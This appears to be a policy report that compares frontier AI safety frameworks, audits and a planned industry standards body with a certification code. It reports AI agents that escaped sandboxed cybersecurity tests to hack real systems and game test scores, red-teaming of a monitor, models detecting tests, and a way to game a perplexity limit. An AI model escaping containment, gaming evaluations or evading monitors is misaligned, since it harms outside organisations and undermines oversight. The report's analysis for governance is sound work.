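That argument is persuasive for the hardest questions, such as whether a model would resist human control, but much of a framework covers more ordinary matters. An auditor could determine today whether a company ran a test before release, installed the filters it had promised and got the required approval.

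### Has anyone recorded a breach?

The clearest case comes from Anthropic itself. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that detects dangerous requests or answers. It then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still no higher than "low". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was glad that Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose.

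Disclosure deserves some credit, but V4 also calls for defined consequences, a deadline and a check that the problem has been fixed. Anthropic does not appear to have published any of these for the classifier, whereas the Responsible Jewellery Council's rules specify all three.

OpenAI's case concerns weaknesses rather than a proven breach. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the working system, but METR has not verified the fixes. Clause 7.9 would require someone to verify them.

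Google and xAI have both faced complaints about late publication. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before its safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished framework and published one in August. Neither company seems to have faced a penalty. No comparable case at Meta has come to light, which could mean that Meta keeps its rules or that nobody has checked.

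### Proposals for a fuller audit

In August 2025, the Forum published a technical report on third-party assessments. It presents them as a supplement to a developer's own work, for example to confirm a result or supply expertise the company lacks. Members remain free to decide whether to commission one, so the report mainly helps companies that are already willing to be assessed.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer assess whether a company is following its framework, a check missing from the current outside work. The paper considers who should do the review, what information they should use, how they should judge compliance, what they should publish, how the findings should affect the company's decisions, and when the review should happen. For each choice it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious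 and a comprehensive option, so a company could begin modestly.

A company that starts modestly might publish only that a review took place, and the public would then learn as little as it does from a shrimp farm's certificate. A short list of the requirements the reviewer checked, with the result for each, would be far more useful and need not reveal anything dangerous.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards, using secure access to confidential information. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest involves an audit of limited duration, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

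The levels would help readers interpret a favourable report, because "audited" can mean a week reading documents or a year with access to the company's computer systems. METR's work at Anthropic examined one subject in depth, but it lasted eleven weeks and the company could refuse requests, so it is closer to the lower end of the scale than to the top.

### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but it does not require developers to hire an outside assessor. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

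The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act goes further. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees that qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, will test its models. It can do without the independent evaluators only if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of such a search. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

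The Code also requires the company to assess, at least once a year, whether it has kept to its framework. The company must record any failures and the reasons for them, identify what it needs to correct, and send the assessment to the Commission's AI Office. This comes close to meeting V4, except that the company reviews itself and need not make the result public.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta signed none of it but must still comply with the Act. California's SB 53 is weaker on outside evaluation, since developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators but don't have to use any.

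### Security, cost and scarce experts

Developers can object that every outsider with access to their secrets is another target for thieves. METR's experience supports this objection a little. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for accessing public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near-misses.

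Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. A compliance review requires less confidential information than a capability test. For example, a reviewer can confirm that a biology test took place on a certain date without seeing the questions or holding a copy of the model.

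The cost looks manageable for companies of this size. Two and a half people for eleven weeks comes to 27.5 weeks of work, or a little over half a year for one person. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, the assessment at Anthropic would have cost

$500,000 × 27.5 / 52 ≈ $264,000,

plus the time of Anthropic's own staff. A review of the whole framework would cost more, perhaps several times as much, and a small developer would feel the expense. None of the five is small.

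The shortage of experts is a better objection. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so money may no longer be the main constraint, but developers want to hire the same people it needs. It would help to have accountants or ordinary auditors check dates, approvals and records, so that the few specialists could concentrate on whether the tests were any good. The two groups would have to work closely together, because an auditor who knows nothing about biology could confirm that a test was run on time without noticing that it was useless.

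## Does anyone measure whether safety frameworks reduce risk?

Nobody has measured how much any safety framework reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A developer could follow its framework fully without making anyone safer. ISEAL's rules on impact monitoring (1.1 and 5.1 to 5.7) would require the developer to explain how its framework is expected to reduce harm and to publish the evidence, favorable or not. Anthropic has done part of this for its own policy. The other four developers do not appear to have published anything similar, and no title on the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications suggests a study of whether its guidance works.

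### What Anthropic expected its policy to do

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it described the "theory of change" behind the 2023 original and judged how each part had turned out.

| What Anthropic hoped for | Its verdict |
|---|---|
| The policy would push its own staff to build safeguards in time | Worked: it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and applied its stricter safeguards from May 2025 |
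| Other developers would adopt similar policies, and laws might follow | Worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and several governments now require frameworks |
| Thresholds would create agreement about when AI had become dangerous | Mostly failed: the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one |
| Governments would help with safeguards that no company could manage alone | Has not happened: government action has been slow |

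Biology is one example of why the thresholds disappointed. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were so easy that passing them didn't prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

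This assessment is fairly candid and comes close to meeting clause 5.3. But the successes it lists are actions by companies and governments, such as building filters and passing laws. None shows that a filter stopped someone who would otherwise have made a weapon. Anthropic also has no comparison group. Other developers may have added similar filters because their own models were becoming dangerous, much as Indonesian palm oil companies cleared less forest whether or not they had made a pledge.

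Companies do not usually advertise their failures, which makes the admissions more believable. However, Anthropic also used them to justify dropping its hardest commitments, so they partly served its interests. Williams and Freund thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow. They thought that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

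Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and promises to grade its own progress openly. One goal is to keep central records of its most important development work. Another is to find more weaknesses in its systems than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do. Achieving the second would be better evidence of safety than achieving the first, but neither would show how much the risk had fallen.

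### Promises to the White House

Outsiders have mostly measured whether companies keep their promises, which is easier than measuring whether the promises help. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the American government, most of them in 2023. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

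The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that someone would need to steal to run a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. This commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total, and an average of 17% means they earned about 8. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points, out of a possible 15 for the five of them.

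The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores. As with ISEAL's members, this does not show that joining made a difference. They were also among the first companies to sign, and they probably publish more anyway because they are large and get a lot of public attention.

A company that scores zero may also have kept its promise without disclosing it, and some of the 16 companies hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor them. They recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, and especially whether they did anything they would not have done without the commitment.

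The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by independent experts, is similarly cautious. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) summarises the Report's November 2025 findings that 12 companies had published frameworks that year but that implementation could be mixed. The 2026 edition adds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested. This weakens a basic assumption of every framework, that tests will show when a model has reached a threshold that requires safeguards.

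### The agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed events much closer to the harm frameworks are meant to prevent. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, had got out of cybersecurity tests and into the computers of organisations not involved in the tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were mainly looking for ways to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those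 198.

An OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance, and testing resumed. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found six in which its model Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had misunderstood each other and left the internet connection open, so Claude had not needed to escape. They had told the model that it had no connection. One model realised that its target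 was real and carried on, but a newer one stopped. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, and disclosed them on 30 July.

More cases followed in early August. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported two more from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute's account of agents that misbehaved in its own tests. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) also mentions a case at Meta and counts five across the three companies. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures alone add up to six if both of OpenAI's later cases are included, so the total depends on what counts as an incident.

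### Had the developers planned for this?

OpenAI had anticipated the general danger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists loss of control among its risks, including models that evade their developer's controls. But under OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model needs safeguards during development only if it reaches the Critical level. At the level below, safeguards are mainly required for release, and these agents caused the damage before they were released.

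The damage also happened during the kind of test that frameworks rely on. Under clause 5.2, this is an unintended negative effect. Developers still need the tests, but any account of what a framework achieves should include the risk of running them.

Fortune (2026) reported that some outside experts thought OpenAI had also broken its own rules. The dispute had begun in February, when critics claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said this model had not shown. That argument would be much harder to make about the July agents, which reportedly worked on their own for days.

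OpenAI changed its practice more quickly than its written rules. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered the planned rewrite. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a large training run, but OpenAI was still working on a framework to make them official.

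The pause is some evidence that frameworks matter. OpenAI gave two reasons for it: the incident, and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did reach that level and needed stronger safeguards. A threshold may therefore have helped persuade a company to accept an expensive pause. But the two reasons arose within weeks of each other, so nobody can tell whether the threshold would have been enough without the incident.

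Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It added a filter that blocks escape attempts, and asked outside testers to check that tests are properly sealed and their tasks solvable. There is no sign that it changed the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose latest version had taken effect three weeks before the disclosure.

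### Why the usual methods fail

Researchers could evaluate palm oil certification because they had thousands of plantations and could measure the forest on each one every year. Catastrophes from AI are too rare for that. Take the earlier example of a 1% chance each year, and suppose that it applies to a developer without a framework. To be 95% confident that frameworks had brought the chance below 1%, one would need *n* developer-years without a catastrophe, where

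0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 299.

Five developers would take about 60 years to provide them, even if the danger stayed the same from one model to the next, which it does not. A comparison group is just as hard to find, because most of the leading developers already have a framework and those without one tend to be different kinds of company.

A single safeguard is easier to test than a whole framework. Anthropic tries to remove training tasks on which a model can earn a good score by cheating. To see what happens without this safeguard, it trained a model on 80 such tasks and put it in simulations that resembled the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out and attack other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

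This is a real comparison, and it supports the assumption that cheating in training leads to worse behaviour later. But it probably exaggerates the benefit of the safeguard, because all 80 tasks were faulty, whereas Anthropic had flagged a little over 10% of the tasks in its normal training for problems of various kinds.

### What could be counted instead

Near misses are the most obvious substitute, since they happen often enough to count. Anthropic's figures work out to one harmful run in about 23,500. The UK institute's agents took unauthorised action online in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, according to Cross. The two rates are not comparable, because Anthropic counted only break-ins, while the institute counted unauthorised actions more broadly and had deliberately given at least some agents internet access. To produce a useful yearly figure, a company would need to keep its definition of a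 near miss fixed and report how many runs it searched. Even then, the figure might rise only because the company searched more thoroughly.

Google DeepMind and xAI appear to have disclosed no similar cases, but this is little evidence that none occurred unless we know whether they looked. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the Anthropic cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but outside registers like this one can include only what somebody reveals.

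The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, would not help much. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require companies to report incidents only when they happen outside "structured testing", so the reporting rule apparently would not have covered that incident.

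Developers could also publish how often their safeguards fail. This matters because attackers can keep trying. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of getting through at least once.

OpenAI has published some figures of this kind. It found that the software and instructions used with ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during the same test. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this type of behaviour. A test on a different kind of incident would be more convincing. Anthropic's count of faulty training tasks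 is also useful. But each company published its numbers to explain a particular failure, and readers need them every year to see a trend.

A third option is to check past forecasts of risk. A developer could state, for example, the chance that one of its agents will break into an outside system in the next six months. A standard score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), where lower is better.

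| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

One forecast proves little, but dozens would show whether a company tends to be overconfident. None of the five developers seems to publish forecasts in this form. Anthropic's risk reports use words such as "low", which nobody can score. In its reviews of those reports, METR assesses the reasoning at the time rather than recording how the predictions turned out. In a later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about how its models behave. It could use that process to publish numerical forecasts, along with the results of previous ones.

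## What would the code ask of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to launch another industry body by early 2027, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and decide which auditors are qualified. These roles would make it much more like an ISEAL scheme than the Frontier Model Forum is. It is too early to score the Authority, but its founders can still change the design, so the ISEAL Code may be more useful to them now than after the launch.

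### From an essay to a working group

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the original proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. It called for an American standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to run.

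The body would set a threshold on a group of benchmarks and count any model above it as a frontier model. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, while models below the threshold would be exempt. Developers would help to design the first tests, but Hassabis wanted the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

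Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who welcomed the idea. Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year and that the signals from the Trump administration were "very positive" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

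The federal part then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

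Most of what is known about the new plan comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. The most detailed summary of that report is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which is in Chinese. Nine days before The Information's report, OpenAI had confirmed only the outline of the plan, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

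| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal | OpenAI's own statement |
| OpenAI wants common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents | OpenAI's own statement |
| The name, the launch date and the absence of government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| Support for outside testing before release, and a system for qualifying auditors | Unnamed sources |
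| Rules on how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises | Unnamed sources |
| Candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser | Unnamed sources, who said the group had not approached everyone on the list |

The second row comes from OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which also argues that the United States should lead. It sets out what OpenAI wants from shared standards in general, so it does not confirm what the Authority will do. By early December, the Authority did not seem to have launched or to have a charter or list of members.

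### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as the model, and the companies have reportedly kept that model. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, who pay for it. Much of its power comes from the law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. A broker that it expels can therefore no longer do most of its business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, invites public comment on its proposed rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

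The reported plan includes neither a public supervisor nor compulsory membership. A developer that disliked a finding could leave the Authority and keep selling the same model. Members could sign contracts that allow fines or require a year's notice before leaving, and clause 2.7 of the ISEAL Code would require enforceable agreements of some kind. But Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers are still undefined, and a contract cannot bind a company that never joins.

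The companies could copy the makeup of FINRA's board without any new law. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on that board, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. If the Authority had nine seats, four of them for AI companies, and decided by simple majority, the companies could neither pass a rule alone nor block one that the other five members supported. If passing a rule took six votes, the companies could block any rule by voting together.

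A public majority can also weaken over time. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest. This is a particular danger in AI because many people who understand the technology have worked for a developer, advise one or hope to do either.

### The plan against the code

The ISEAL code would fit the Authority better than it fits the Forum. The Authority would be the scheme owner, developers would be its clients, and auditors would be its assurance providers. The table covers five of the code's main requirements. The Authority has to hold the consultation before it adopts its first standard, and the oversight of auditors has to be ready when they start work.

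| Requirement | Hassabis's proposal | The reported plan |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced body decides on the standard (6.9, 6.10) | Partly included: independent experts and open-source developers, but no seats for affected groups | Left open |
| Two rounds of public consultation (6.5) | Omitted: only consultation with frontier developers on tests | No mention |
| Published comments and responses (6.7) | Omitted | No mention |
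| Oversight that is independent of the auditors (7.18, 7.19) | Left open: outside auditors, but no account of who checks them | Partly included: the Authority would qualify auditors |
| A complaints route open to everyone (3.5) | Omitted | No mention |

"No mention" is weak evidence against the plan, because journalists rarely ask about complaints procedures and the founders may not have considered them yet. But the group was reportedly discussing who should run the Authority before anyone had described how outsiders could influence its rules.

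The code would also require the Authority to explain why it is needed and how it complements existing standards (6.2, 6.3). The Forum already has a mandate to identify good practices, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models. According to 李, some members of the working group think the center has too few resources and want the Authority to add tests, but they had not settled how to divide the work. To publish terms of reference, the founders would have to settle this or at least show that they had not.

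The most promising part of the plan is qualifying auditors, since nobody currently does this for organisations such as METR. But clause 7.19 requires the overseer to be independent of the auditors but not of their clients. Three developers could therefore control the body that decides who is fit to audit them without breaching the clause.

The choice of advisers could create another conflict of interest. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, was reportedly on the list of possible scientific advisers. METR would be an obvious applicant for the Authority's approval, so Barnes, if appointed, would have to stay out of that decision. Clause 2.5, on threats to impartiality, would require the Authority to plan for such cases.

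Nobody has reported who would choose and pay the auditors. The Council on Foreign Relations compares developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes using only neutral, non-industry money to write the safety standards, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This proposal is stricter than the ISEAL Code, which would only require the Authority to disclose its sources of income (2.10).

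### Perplexity as a test case

An argument between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how hard it would be to write the first standard. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development, set using a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit.

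Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each word that actually came next. (Strictly, they use tokens, which can be parts of words.) For *N* words,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*, and perplexity = e^loss.

If the model gives the right word a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4. A better model that gives it 1/3 has a perplexity of 3. OpenAI would measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

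Perplexity looks excellent under clause 6.16, which requires a standard to be measurable. Two auditors who tested the same model on the same passage would get the same number, which they could not do with a phrase such as "many hardened real-world critical systems". But according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each developer currently measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so the levels cannot be compared. A standard-setter could fix that by choosing one secret passage and one unit.

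Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

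| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse at almost no cost, without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose a developer trains a model this way, one word in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those words a probability of one in a billion. If its perplexity would otherwise be 4, its loss becomes

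(199/200) × ln 4 + (1/200) × ln 1,000,000,000 ≈ 1.48,

and its perplexity rises to about 4.4. The model would pass a limit of 4.2 and be just as good at writing software or planning an attack, apart from some odd spelling. An auditor might notice a trick this crude, but a subtler one would be harder to find.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic's experiment with faulty training tasks partly supports this concern.

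These objections do not make perplexity useless. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on it would do some good and would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models with downloadable weights improve about 52% as fast when perplexity stays the same (95% range 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading developers, a cap would cut the speed of progress by roughly half at best. Ivanov doubts the estimate would fully apply to them, especially if a cap made developers put all their effort into the other stages of training.

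Clause 6.16 also requires a standard to address its intended outcomes, and perplexity meets this requirement less well. Alongside it, Kaplan would track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger but are harder to measure, as METR's widely varying estimates of Anthropic's progress showed. An auditable standard would probably need both kinds of measure, and a trial on existing models (6.8) to find out how often they give conflicting results.

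The OpenAI proposal also leaves out most of what an auditor would need. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But they published the idea before anyone had adopted it, and within days a competitor and several outsiders had found serious problems. Finding such problems is the purpose of a public consultation, and clause 6.7 would also require OpenAI to answer them.

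### Who would write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

This worry is reasonable even though smaller models would probably be exempt. 李 says that Meta and many open-source developers would not be part of the first evaluations, but that the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. By then the three founders would have written rules that suited their own products. For example, a company that runs its model on its own computers could follow a rule that developers must monitor every user, but a company that lets people download its model could not.

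ISEAL's requirement for a balanced decision-making body would help protect open-source developers if they got seats before the Authority wrote its first standard. The 2014 code's ban on favouring a particular technology would have protected them further, but ISEAL has dropped it.

Others object to any self-policing. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Someone who had worked with the Forum reportedly said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about a risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's record gives this view some support, since after more than three years it still has no requirements for its members. Foreign governments may also be reluctant to follow an American standards body, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why China would.

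The best defence of the plan is that three companies can agree on rules sooner than a divided government can pass a law. The federal attempt had already failed, so without the plan there may be no common American standard in the near term. OpenAI also argues that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

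But the speed advantage is smaller than it sounds. California's law was already in force when Hassabis published the proposal, and the Authority still had not launched nearly five months later. Proper consultation would add little delay. Rounds of 60 and 30 days, with two months to revise the draft, would take about five months, so an Authority that began in January with a draft ready could adopt its first standard in June. Members could follow the draft voluntarily in the meantime.
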